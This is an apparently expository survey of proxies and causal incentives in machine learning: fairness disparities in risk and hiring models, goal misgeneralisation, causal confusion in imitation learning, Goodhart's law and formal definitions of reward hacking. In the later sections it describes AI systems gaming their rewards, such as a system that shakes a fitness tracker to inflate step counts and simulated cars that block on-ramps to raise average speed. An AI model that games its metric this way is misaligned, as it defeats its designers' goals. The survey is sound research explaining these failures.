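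A model without race underestimated the risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants. When Zink and colleagues added race, both on its own and in combination with family history, the predictions matched observed risks better in both groups. Black participants made up 74.4% of the half of the sample with the highest predicted risk, up from 66.1%. The model's overall ability to rank people by risk barely improved.

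The parallel is inexact because some of the change comes from cancer being somewhat more common among the Black participants, not from unreliable family histories. Zink and colleagues also warn that adding race may not help if the model overfits or learns from a biased label.

Adding race to a medical formula has done harm elsewhere. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (2025) describes an adjustment that raised estimates of kidney function by about 16% for Black patients, based on the conjecture that they had more muscle. The adjustment made their kidneys look healthier than they were, which delayed diagnosis and eligibility for transplants. The theorem doesn't justify such an adjustment, because it covers only optimal predictors and doesn't show that any particular correction is accurate. Doctors and researchers have not agreed on a general rule for using race.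 According to *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (2023), some institutions have removed race from their algorithms over concerns about profiling, while others worry that removing it makes predictions less accurate, especially for minority patients.

### An innocent feature that carries a penalty

Equal or even shrinking group averages can hide a penalty that reaches people through one particular feature. Ashurst and colleagues show this with a model that learns to reproduce human reviewers' scores for job applicants, again from the degree alone. The reviewers consider maths and statistics equally valuable and give each a score of 5, but they unfairly add 1 for men and subtract 1 for women. Men make up 80% of the maths graduates and women 80% of the statistics graduates. Under squared error, the best predictions are

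maths: 5 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 5.6
statistics: 5 − 0.8 + 0.2 = 4.4

The model lowers its prediction for applicants with statistics degrees because more women study statistics. An auditor who considers a degree a reasonable basis for hiring might see that gender influences the prediction only through the degree, and approve the model.

To detect the problem, Ashurst and colleagues compare path-specific effects. A path-specific effect is the average change in a variable when the attribute switches from one value to another but the change travels only along chosen paths, with everything else behaving as if the attribute had stayed the same. For a set of paths P, the path-specific introduced effect is

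PSIE = |effect on Ŷ along P| − |effect on Y along P|

If there are as many men as women, switching from man to woman along the paths through the degree lowers the chance of a maths degree from 0.8 to 0.2 and the average prediction from 5.36 to 4.64. The reviewers' scores don't depend on the degree, so the effect on them along these paths is zero and the PSIE is 0.72. ITV doesn't capture this effect, because the labels differ by 2 between men and women and the predictions by only 0.72. The resulting ITV of −1.28 looks like an improvement.

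In this example the degree passes the substitution test as a proxy for gender, because it reduces the expected squared error by 0.36 when gender is hidden and by nothing when gender is known. If the model were given gender, it would stop penalising statistics, but it would predict 6 for every man and 4 for every woman, which reproduces the reviewers' bias in full. An ITV of zero is therefore a sensible goal only when the labels are acceptable.

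The labels in this example are biased, but a PSIE can also arise with fair labels. Ashurst and colleagues change the example so that the difference in scores comes from coding experience, which is relevant to the job and more common among the men. The labels are now fair, but the model still gives statistics graduates lower scores because more of them are women. A better remedy in this case would be to give the model coding experience as an input, so that the degree would no longer improve its predictions.

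They prove that a diagram allows an incentive for a positive PSIE along P if and only if P contains a directed path from the attribute to the prediction through a requisite feature. This is the condition for a response incentive on the attribute, restricted to the paths in P. The measure can also help the analyst decide which variables to label as proxies, a choice that Kilbertus and colleagues left open. A feature is a candidate if it carries a larger effect to the prediction than to the label.

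It also exposes a risk in methods that train a model not to reproduce effects along paths labelled unfair. Suppose the designer includes gender as an input but prevents the model's output from depending on it directly. The best the model can do is go back to 5.6 for maths and 4.4 for statistics, which moves part of the forbidden effect to a path that everyone had approved.

Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, split the disparity in a decision into the part it inherits and the part that thresholding adds, along each kind of causal path. In their simplest example, a company has hired 49% of female applicants and 51% of male applicants. A model that uses only gender and applies a threshold of one half hires every man and no women. They define the margin complement as the thresholded decision minus the score, which is −0.49 for each woman and +0.49 for each man. The gap of 1 between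 men's and women's hiring rates is the sum of 0.02 from the original outcomes and 0.98 from the margin complement. Because this model already uses gender, the example again shows that giving a model the sensitive attribute does not prevent thresholding from adding disparity.

Under standard assumptions about confounding, Plecko and Bareinboim prove that an optimal squared-error score that takes the attribute as an input has the same direct, indirect and spurious effects as the true outcome. Any further disparity in the decision must come from the threshold. They propose that regulators treat the disparity already in the outcome separately from the disparity the threshold adds. American discrimination law allows a business to use some factors that correlate with a protected attribute if they are necessary to the business. Under what they call weak business necessity, a decision may pass on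 the outcome's existing disparity through such a factor but may not add to it. Strong business necessity permits the addition too. If the degree counted as necessary in the hiring-test example, the weak version would permit a gap of 0.012 and the strong version the full 0.6.

### How often the incentive appears

The graphical conditions are easy to meet, since most useful features have some association with gender or race. Meeting them shows only that a disparity is possible, so Ashurst and colleagues ran a simulation to see how often one arises. They generated random diagrams with six variables and random probabilities, and kept 1,000 models for each condition. Of the models that met the condition for arbitrary loss functions, 20% had an ITV above 0.01 under zero-one loss. Of those that met the stricter condition, 16% had an ITV above 0.01 under a P-admissible loss. Changing the number of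 variables or the density of arrows made little difference.

Ashurst and colleagues take this as evidence that the incentive arises in a large proportion of cases. But about four in five of the models that met a condition had negligible or no introduced variation, so a diagram that meets one is weak evidence of a problem. The percentages also don't estimate how common the problem is in practice, because real hiring or medical data don't follow randomly drawn probabilities, and trained models are often far from optimal. An auditor who has a deployed model's predictions, the true outcomes and the sensitive attribute can calculate ITV directly from group averages. Calculating PSIE usually also requires the causal graph, and sometimes the exact functions that relate the variables.

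## When the proxy stops tracking the target

The hiring and music predictors added disparities even though nothing changed between training and use. Often, though, the relationships between variables do change, which machine-learning researchers call distribution shift. For example, a recommender trained on data from new fitness trackers may later have to rely on data from worn-out trackers, or from trackers that people carry in a swinging handbag.

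The argument that distribution shift makes proxies dangerous has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Training rewards the system for acting on a proxy X.
2. X and the target Y agree in training.
3. X and Y come apart in use.
4. The system still acts on X.
5. So it fails at Y, while remaining competent.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) distinguish goal misgeneralisation from capability failure. A system with a capability failure stops doing anything sensible in a new situation, whereas one with goal misgeneralisation keeps its skills but pursues a goal that agreed with the intended one only in training. They consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous, because a capable system can reach very bad outcomes that an incompetent one would reach only by accident.

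### How far the proxy has to slip

Suppose the recommender learned to follow a step count that matched activity with probability 0.8 in training, and that the count matches activity with probability q in use. Following the count then earns q, and ignoring it earns 0.5. If q falls to 0.6, the recommender does worse than in training but is still right to follow the count. If q falls below 0.5, ignoring the count is better than following it, and doing the opposite of what it shows is better still, earning 1 − q. At q = 0.1, the recommender earns 0.1 by following the count, while one that knew about the change could earn 0.9 by doing the opposite.

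A proxy can also stop being worth following even if the tracker hasn't changed. Suppose the company starts selling to athletes, who are active with probability 0.9, and the tracker is still right 80% of the time whether or not the user is active. Following the count earns 0.8, but always recommending a high intake now earns 0.9. Most low counts come from active users whose trackers were wrong, since P(A = high | S = low) = 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69.

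So X and Y coming apart is a matter of degree, and the right response depends on what changed.

### When training can't separate proxy from target

The first premise is often stronger than it needs to be. Suppose the step count copied activity perfectly in training and the recommender observed both. Neither would be material given the other, as with the two displays that always agreed. Training would never show the recommender a case where they differ, so it would give no reason to prefer one policy for those cases over another:

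| When activity and count disagree, the recommender | Utility in training | Utility in use |
|---|---|---|
| follows activity | 1 | 1 |
| follows the count | 1 | q |
| always recommends high | 1 | (1 + q)/2 |
| always recommends low | 1 | (1 + q)/2 |

The objective is correct here, and the recommender can see the target. The policy it learns depends on the learning algorithm's inductive biases, meaning its tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. The graphical criterion classifies the count as nonrequisite, but that only guarantees that some optimal policy ignores the count, not that the recommender will learn such a policy.

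A few tracker errors in training would break the tie only slightly. If the count and the activity differ 1% of the time, an agent that follows activity scores 1 and one that follows the count scores 0.99. A training process that stops within 0.02 of the best score could produce either agent.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proves a general version of this. It calls a situation "distinguishing" if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal scores more than C below the best possible on the true goal. Scores run from 0 to 1. Let α be the proportion of distinguishing situations in training and β the larger proportion in use. If training guarantees only a score within ε of the best, and α ≤ ε, then training can accept a policy that, in use, is optimal for the proxy goal but scores more than βC below the best possible on the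 true goal. For example, if the count and activity disagree in 90% of cases in use, a recommender that learned to follow the count scores 0.1. The theorem leaves out inductive biases, so it shows that this outcome is possible but not that it is likely.

### Causal confusion in imitation learning

Some learning systems rely on the proxy rather than the target. In imitation learning, a system learns a task from recordings of an expert. In the simplest version, behavioral cloning, it learns to predict the expert's action from its own observations. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two models that learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. The first model learns to brake when the light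 is on and drives badly, while the second learns to brake for pedestrians.

Suppose a recording covers 100 moments and the driver brakes during ten consecutive ones. The brake light shows whether the driver was braking a moment earlier. A model that brakes exactly when the light is on makes only two mistakes, one when the driver starts braking and one when the driver stops, so it predicts the driver's action correctly 98% of the time. But when this model drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, and the model doesn't brake while the light is off, so the car never brakes.

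The light tracked the need to brake because an expert was driving. It stopped doing so when the model took over, even though the car and the road hadn't changed. So when a system's own past actions influence a proxy, deploying the system can be enough to make the proxy stop tracking the target.

De Haan and colleagues tested this on five standard control tasks, including a simulated hopping robot and the Atari game Pong. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, but for some they added the expert's previous action to the observations, shown in the games as a small symbol on the screen. All the networks learned to predict the expert's actions on held-out recordings with almost no error. As the number of demonstrations grew, the networks that didn't see the previous action approached the expert's performance. The others needed many more demonstrations to do equally well, or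 never caught up. In Pong, the networks that saw the previous action played worse even though they predicted the expert's actions better.

De Haan and colleagues also cite a driving experiment by Wang, Devin and colleagues in a realistic video game. Giving a model the car's recent positions improved its predictions on held-out recordings, but the model drove only about half as far as it did without them (144.92 against 268.95) and had more collisions on average (6.49 against 3.38). The collision figures varied widely between runs, so the difference in distance is the clearer result.

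These results are consistent with the rule that the value of information is never negative, because that rule compares optimal policies for a given objective and a given set of probabilities. The networks were trained to predict an expert in situations the expert had created, and the extra observation could help with that. When the networks did the driving or playing, they created different situations, which the training objective didn't cover.

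### Intervening to find the causes

Recordings alone may not show whether the light causes the braking or the reverse, so de Haan and colleagues use targeted interventions. Any subset of the n observed variables could be what influences the expert, so there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. They train a single network on randomly masked observations and tell it which variables are masked, so it learns a policy for every set. To find the right set, they ask an expert, if one is available, what to do in the states where the policies disagree most. Otherwise, they run different policies in the environment and compare the total rewards.

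Running the policies identified the right causes on the two simplest tasks within tens of episodes. A competing method that also learns by acting in the environment needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on the hopping robot. Asking the expert worked on these two tasks but not on the Atari games, possibly because agreeing with the expert is itself an imperfect proxy for winning.

The method also needs variables that separate causes from irrelevant information. After de Haan and colleagues mixed the observations so that each number combined all the original variables, rewards on one task fell from −137 to −145 when they ran the policies and from −140 to −165 when they asked the expert.

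Later researchers have tried to make the remedy easier to apply. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) criticises the original tests as simplified, since the experimenters added the misleading variable themselves. It focuses on the common case where the misleading information is the previous action, which lets the system train entirely from recordings. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues change only the system's starting state, and need neither an expert to question nor a reward. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never masks a variable that influences the expert. They demonstrate it only on two simple control problems, which doesn't show that it would work for a real car.

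### The coin at the end of the level

In reinforcement learning, the system learns from rewards for its own actions instead of from an expert. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The levels otherwise varied a lot, so the agents had to learn general skills instead of memorising a route.

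In testing, the coin was in a random accessible place. The agents still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. In training, "move right" had earned the same reward as "get the coin", and it was apparently easier to learn.

Langosco and colleagues then varied how often the coin was placed randomly during training. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the agents much better at pursuing the coin, and more randomisation helped further. They also estimated how often an agent that ignored the coin would hit it by accident. Even the agents that had only seen the coin at the end of levels during training missed it less often than such an agent would, so they did not ignore it completely.

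Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). When they made the coin invisible, their original agent's rewards hardly changed, which suggests that it got the coin only by running into it. They also varied the coin's position instead of how often it moved. An agent trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere.

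A little variety in training isn't always enough to stop an agent from relying on a proxy. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, then retrained it with the cheese scattered over larger and larger regions around the corner. The mouse kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though the corner had become an unreliable guide. In another game, agents used keys to open chests and were rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect keys they had no use for.

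These experiments support the claim that a system can keep acting on a proxy after it stops tracking the target. They are less informative about how often this happens. Langosco and colleagues argue that complex tasks commonly contain proxies, but that a proxy's presence doesn't mean the system will learn to pursue it. Shah and colleagues note that they designed many of their examples to show the failure, so the examples provide little evidence about its likelihood.

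### Is the proxy evidence or a goal?

While the coin is always at the end, an agent that uses the end only as evidence of where the coin is behaves just like one whose goal is to reach the end. The two should behave differently when they get better information about the target. If both could see the coin elsewhere, the first agent would turn towards it.

The CoinRun agent could see the coin and ran past it, which counts against the evidence interpretation. But the agent may never have learned that the coin's appearance mattered, because it didn't need that information in training. A better test gives the agent information it should already know how to use.

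One of Shah and colleagues' cases comes closer to this. An agent in a simulated 3D world has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes each time. It is rewarded for each correct sphere and penalised for each wrong one, and it observes its past rewards. In training, a partner sometimes visits the spheres in the right order, and the agent learns to follow it. When Shah and colleagues replaced this partner with one that took the worst possible order, the agent kept following despite repeated penalties and did far worse than an agent acting at random.

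If the agent had been using the partner only as evidence about the right order, the penalties should have made it stop. But the partner was never wrong in training, so an agent that had become completely certain of its reliability would also keep following it. One could rule this out by training the agent with some unreliable partners, checking that it abandons them after a penalty, and then testing it with a new one. The agent's developers have suggested training with a wider range of partners as a remedy, which would also make the test more informative.

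Other experiments can determine which proxy goal best describes an agent's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues let the CoinRun agent pass through the wall at the end of the level, to test whether it was trying to reach the wall or just moving right. It went through in all 114 trials, which suggests it was just moving right. Yet the critic, which estimates future rewards, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall. The system had therefore learned two different proxies, one in the critic and one in the part that chooses actions, which the critic helps to train.

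"Goal" in these studies describes a system's behaviour, and the system doesn't need to represent the goal internally or want anything. Shah and colleagues say that goal misgeneralisation occurs if the system is capable of the intended task in the new situation but its behaviour fits some other goal. They count it as capable if a little further training or a better prompt would make it do the task well.

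This definition also covers language models. Shah and colleagues gave the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher ten examples of a dialogue in which the computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns. When there were no unknowns, it asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?" before answering. Always asking at least one question was consistent with all ten examples. This shows that the failure can occur without reinforcement learning, but Gopher is several years old, so the result doesn't show how often current models do the same.

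It can be hard to tell whether the learned goal or the reward is at fault. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to be informative from harmless questions, where this was the right goal. But the people rating its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded harmful answers too, in which case the reward was at fault. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both faults can occur together, when designers specify a goal imperfectly and the system then generalises it badly.

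### What a robust agent must have learned

An agent that adapts to changes in its proxies needs to know something about why they track their targets. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that adapts well enough to a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment.

The shifts considered here change one or more variables by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on other variables, such as setting a variable to a constant or reversing it. They can also be random mixtures of such changes, or hide some of the agent's observations. The agent knows which shift has occurred but can't retrain. Knowing the shift makes the task easier, so an agent that isn't told what has changed needs at least the same knowledge.

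An agent needs causal knowledge to adapt to a shift, as the tracker example shows. Suppose the agent learns that someone has reversed the step count. If activity causes the count, the count now matches activity only 20% of the time, so the agent should do the opposite of what the count indicates. If the count influences activity, the two still match 80% of the time, so the agent should keep following the count. The data from before the shift fit both causal graphs, so an agent trained only on those data can't tell which response is right.

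The proof recovers the model from the agent's decisions. Suppose that with probability r we set activity to high and let the tracker work normally, and otherwise we set activity to low and the count to high. The agent knows r and sees a high count. If p is the probability that high activity produces a high count, the agent should recommend a high intake when

r · p > 1 − r

so it switches its recommendation at r = 1/(1 + p). If we see it switch at r = 0.556, we can infer that p is 0.8. If activity had no influence on the count, and the count were high half the time, the agent would switch at 0.667. Richens and Everitt use the same idea to work backwards from utility, one variable at a time, until they have the whole causal graph and its probabilities.

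The theorem makes two main assumptions: the decision does not influence anything else that affects utility, and the best policy depends on the probabilities in the environment. The first assumption holds for predictions but not for a character moving through a game. The result holds for almost all models, but not for finely tuned ones in which a variable influences utility without ever affecting the best decision.

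If the agent is always optimal, the recovered model is exact. If the agent only stays within δ of the best expected utility under every shift, the model is approximate and may lack weak causal connections. Its errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to work out approximately optimal policies.

"Learned" here means that the agent's policies for all the shifts together contain the same information as the causal model. The theorem doesn't show that the agent stores this information as a graph or reasons with it explicitly.

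Later research covers agents that act over several steps. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent able to achieve a wide range of goals must also have a model of its environment encoded in its policy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends that claim to agents that see only part of their environment. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites the original theorem along with another extension, which covers decisions that influence the environment.

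### What the theorem implies about proxies

A robust agent can still use proxies. One of Richens and Everitt's diagrams includes a variable that affects utility only through the agent's decision. The variable is useful because it is a proxy for a cause of utility. The agent has to learn how this variable relates to its causes to know when and how to rely on it.

The theorem also implies that if the training data fit two causal models that require different responses to a shift, no learning method can guarantee the right response from those data alone. Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), in *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, use this to explain the CoinRun result. The coin causes the reward, but because the coin was always at the end of the level during training, the data don't separate its effect on the reward from the effect of reaching the end. They conclude that the agent couldn't have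 learned the causal graph and therefore couldn't generalise.

That conclusion seems too strong. CoinRun doesn't meet the original theorem's assumptions, since the agent's actions change its position. Also, an agent that can see its target may not need a causal model of the proxy. A recommender that observes activity and follows it does well whatever happens to the tracker, even if it has no model of the tracker. Similarly, an agent that happened to learn to pursue the coin would succeed wherever the coin was. The training data allowed the agent to learn this but couldn't guarantee it.

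A good causal model does not ensure that the agent has the right goal. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can use the same model to pursue any objective defined on the model's variables. For example, an agent that wanted to reach the end of a game level could use its knowledge of the game to get there more reliably. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) similarly argues that if a system plans ahead using a biased estimate of the reward, improving its predictions about the world can make it pursue the wrong goal more competently.

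### Choosing the training situations

If proxy and target rarely diverge in training, an obvious remedy is to add cases where they do, but this requires knowing which proxies to separate from the target. The designers of CoinRun levels could move the coin once they knew that the agent was moving to the right. But many things stay fixed throughout training without anyone noticing, and Shah and colleagues stress how hard it is to anticipate every relevant kind of variety.

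Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose letting an adversary choose the situations, looking for those where the agent's regret is highest. Regret is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible one. If the recommender follows the step count when it could follow activity, the adversary will choose days when the two disagree, and the recommender will score 0 when it could score 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable will also score within ε of the best score in use, whatever mix of the available situations it meets.

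In experiments on simulated mazes and similar grid worlds, ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels led to goal misgeneralisation. Regret-based training methods did so less often, but they didn't always find the policy the theorem describes. These methods need a training environment that can produce situations where the proxy and the target differ, and a reward that is correct in those situations. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper about the game of that name, presents a method meant to avoid the need for correct rewards. Its agent keeps learning on levels where the coin has moved, without any reward information from those levels, and goes on to pursue the coin.

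The guarantee is strongest when the agent can see the target. A recommender that sees only the step count can lose the benefit of the count by guarding against the worst case. If the tracker might be always right or always wrong, following the count risks a regret of 1, and so does doing the opposite. The recommender can get the best guarantee, a regret of 0.5, by ignoring the count, but it would then give up the 0.3 that an ordinary tracker is worth.

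An agent can avoid this sacrifice if it can find out what has changed. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* describes agents that keep track of both the state of the world and how likely each possible shift is, and shows that standard planning methods can be adapted to this. Suppose the tracker is equally likely to be ordinary, with accuracy 0.8, or reversed, with accuracy 0.2. With no other information, the recommender's best expected utility is only 0.5. One laboratory test of the user's activity would show whether the count was right that day, and the recommender would then be 80% sure which kind of tracker it had. Its best expected utility on later days would rise to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A recommender whose goal was to match the count would have no reason to run the test.

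## When the agent can influence the proxy

A recommender makes a mistake if it trusts the step count from a tracker that someone else has shaken, because the count no longer reflects the user's activity. But if the recommender can shake the tracker itself and its reward depends on the count, shaking may be its best option. Whether an agent has a reason to do this depends on whether its decision can change the variable and what it would gain from the change.

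### What control would be worth

Value of control is the gain in the best attainable expected utility from choosing how a variable behaves as well as choosing the decision. In their 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues let the agent replace the function that determines a variable X with a new function g that uses the same inputs. X has positive value of control if

max_π E[U] < max_{π, g} E[U_g]

where U_g is the utility when X follows g.

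As before, the firmware works with probability 0.6 and otherwise makes the step count a coin flip, so the calorie recommender earns 0.8 by following the count. If the recommender could make the firmware work every day, the count would always match activity and the recommender would earn 1, so control of the firmware is worth 0.2. Control of activity is also worth 0.2, because the recommender could keep the user active every day and always recommend a high intake, without looking at the tracker.

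Everitt and colleagues (2019) distinguish control for information from direct control. Firmware offers control for information. Better firmware raises utility only by improving the recommendation, so its path to utility runs through the decision (F → S → D → U). Activity offers direct control because it has an arrow into utility that bypasses the decision. Some variables offer both kinds of control.

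A diagram allows positive value of control on X if and only if its minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to utility. The app's distance estimate therefore has no value of control for a recommender that sees the step count, because the minimal reduction removes the only directed path from the estimate to utility.

Value of control and value of information often occur together, but a variable can have one without the other. A recommender could benefit from seeing dirty gym clothes, but dirtying the clothes would make nobody fitter. The reverse is true of the tracker's designer. A better designer would have produced better firmware, but a recommender that already knows the state of the firmware learns nothing more from knowing about the designer.

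### Control through the decision

An agent might gain from controlling something that it has no means of controlling. The calorie recommender's decision influences neither the firmware nor the user's activity, so the value of controlling them doesn't tell us how it will behave. Everitt and colleagues' 2021 paper therefore defines an instrumental control incentive, which also requires the decision to influence the variable. There is such an incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

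E[U_{X_d} | observations] ≠ E[U | observations]

for some decision d. On the left, X takes the value it would have had under d, while everything else follows the decision the agent actually made. The two sides differ only if the decision's effect on X matters to utility.

The graphical test is a directed path from the decision to utility that passes through X:

D → … → X → … → U

An agent has no instrumental control incentive on a variable that it affects only as a side effect. For example, an exercise plan may lead to dirty gym clothes, but the agent has no such incentive on the clothes if nothing it values depends on them.

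### Shaking the tracker

Suppose a company replaces the calorie recommender with a system that tries to get users moving, and pays it a reward of 1 whenever the day's step count is high. The system can do nothing, give the user an exercise plan, or make the tracker vibrate until the count is high. The plan makes activity high with probability 0.9. Since the tracker is right 80% of the time, the plan makes the count high with probability

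0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

| Decision | Probability of high activity | Probability of a high count |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Exercise plan | 0.9 | 0.74 |
| Shake the tracker | 0.5 | 1 |

The system shakes the tracker. A system that earned its reward for activity would choose the plan.

The diagram has a path from the decision through activity and the count to the reward, so it allows an instrumental control incentive on activity. This model has no such incentive, because once the system shakes the tracker, the count is high whatever the user does, and changing activity would not affect the reward. The incentive on the count remains, because replacing the shaken count with the one the plan would have produced would lower the expected reward from 1 to 0.74.

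A better tracker doesn't fix this. Even with a perfect one, the plan makes the count high with probability 0.9, which is still less than 1. A more accurate tracker does make the system easier to deter. The penalty for shaking has to exceed 0.26 with the ordinary tracker before the system prefers the plan, but only 0.1 with the perfect one.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody relies on it for control. People now use "Goodhart's law" for several different failures, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four of them.

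Regressional Goodhart comes from noise alone. If a metric M is the goal G plus noise, selecting the options with the highest M also selects for high noise. If G and the noise are independent and both have mean 0 and variance 1, an option that scores 4 on the metric has an expected goal value of only 2. Selecting for higher scores still raises the expected goal value here, but by less than the increase in score.

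Under other kinds of noise, optimising the measure may not help at all. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. They call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful, and show that long tails make harm more likely.

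In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between the proxy and the target no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it can tolerate, so its readings stop predicting damage when the wind is strongest.

Causal Goodhart requires an intervention. A company that puts up many windmills where a model predicts strong wind may slow the wind down. Manheim and Garrabrant describe three versions:

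- Someone sets a common cause of the goal and the metric. A teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking removes one reason why their scores on two tests went together.
- Someone sets a variable on the causal chain from the goal to the metric, which cuts the metric off from the goal.
- Someone sets the metric itself, as when a teacher changes the grades.

In a causal diagram with only activity and step count, shaking the fitness tracker is an intervention on the metric, step count. A more detailed diagram would include the tracker's motion between the two, and shaking would then be an intervention on that part of the chain.

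In adversarial Goodhart, the damage comes from an agent whose goals differ from those of whoever chose the metric. The best-known version is the cobra effect, named after a story about colonial India in which the British paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. The step-count system fits this pattern because the company rewarded high counts, and the system found a cause of high counts that the company had treated as fixed. More data from ordinary users would not have revealed the problem, because those users don't shake their trackers.

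### Which proxy rewards are hackable

A designer might hope to find a proxy reward that no amount of optimisation can turn against the true one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, show how rare such proxies are. Let J₁(π) be the expected true reward of a policy π and J₂(π) its expected proxy reward. The two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

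J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

An unhackable proxy never ranks two policies in the opposite order from the true reward, but it may rank two policies as equal when the true reward does not.

The paper's example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where cleaning each room is worth 1. If the owner rewards the robot for the attic and the bedroom but forgets the kitchen, the proxy is unhackable. If the owner rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms, even though it is worth less. For the proxy to be unhackable, the rooms the owner leaves out must not be worth more in total than any single room the owner rewards.

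This works only because the robot has a short list of fixed policies. When an agent can randomise, agreement on every fixed option is no longer enough. Suppose the step-count system can't shake the tracker but can choose between two exercise plans:

| Decision | Probability of high activity | Probability of a high count |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Swimming plan | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Running plan | 0.9 | 0.74 |

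The tracker undercounts swimming, but the three options rank in the same order in both columns. If the system tosses a coin to choose between running and doing nothing, activity is high with probability 0.7 and the count is high with probability 0.62. The coin toss is therefore more likely than swimming to produce a high count, but less likely to produce high activity.

When policies can be mixed in this way, the general argument compares a policy, such as swimming, with mixtures of the best and worst policies. One mixture equals swimming on activity (here, running 75% of the time), and another equals it on the count (running about 42% of the time). For any mixture in between, the two rewards disagree about whether it is better than swimming. They avoid such disagreements only if the two proportions coincide for every policy, in which case both rewards rank all policies identically. Skalse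 and colleagues extend the result to stationary policies, which choose their action probabilities from the current state alone. If all stationary policies are available, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does and those that rank them all equal.

Considering only policies that score nearly the best on the proxy, or only policies that are almost deterministic, doesn't help. But for any finite list of policies that behave differently, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

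Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. A single misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if no training process would ever encounter it. The definition also treats both directions of error alike, although an undiscovered policy with a low proxy reward and a high true reward does no damage. They stress that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked. As evidence that hacking does occur, they cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built proxy rewards by hand and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. In some of those experiments the true reward rose with the proxy at first and then collapsed suddenly, so a designer who checked early in training would have concluded that the proxy was sound.

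### What correlation guarantees

Designers usually pick a proxy because it goes with the target in the behaviour they have seen. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build this into the definition. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and call R̃ a correlated proxy for the true reward R if the two have a positive correlation r over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. The proxy is hackable if some policy that is optimal for R̃ earns less true reward than the base policy:

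J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

This sets a threshold that the stricter definition lacks, so a mediocre result doesn't count as reward hacking if it is still better than what the designer started with.

In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulations, a few autonomous cars help regulate a larger number of human drivers. The true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. The two are clearly correlated when the autonomous cars drive like humans. When the researchers optimised average speed, the autonomous cars blocked the on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the highway but kept the cars on the ramps from ever reaching their destinations.

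Even a perfect correlation doesn't prevent this. Suppose the step-count system's base policy gives the exercise plan on half the days and never shakes the tracker, and the tracker is always right under that policy. The correlation between the count and activity is then 1, and activity is high 70% of the time. The optimal policy for the count is still to shake the tracker, and activity is then high only 50% of the time. Correlation under the base policy constrains the proxy only in situations that the base policy reaches.

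Laidlaw and colleagues therefore limit how far the new policy may move. The occupancy measure μ_π is the distribution of situations and actions that a policy produces. The chi-squared divergence measures how far this distribution lies from the base policy's:

χ² = E_π[μ_π / μ_base − 1]

They prove that, for any policy that stays within situations the base policy sometimes reaches,

(gain in R) / σ_R ≥ (1/r) · [(gain in R̃) / σ_R̃ − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

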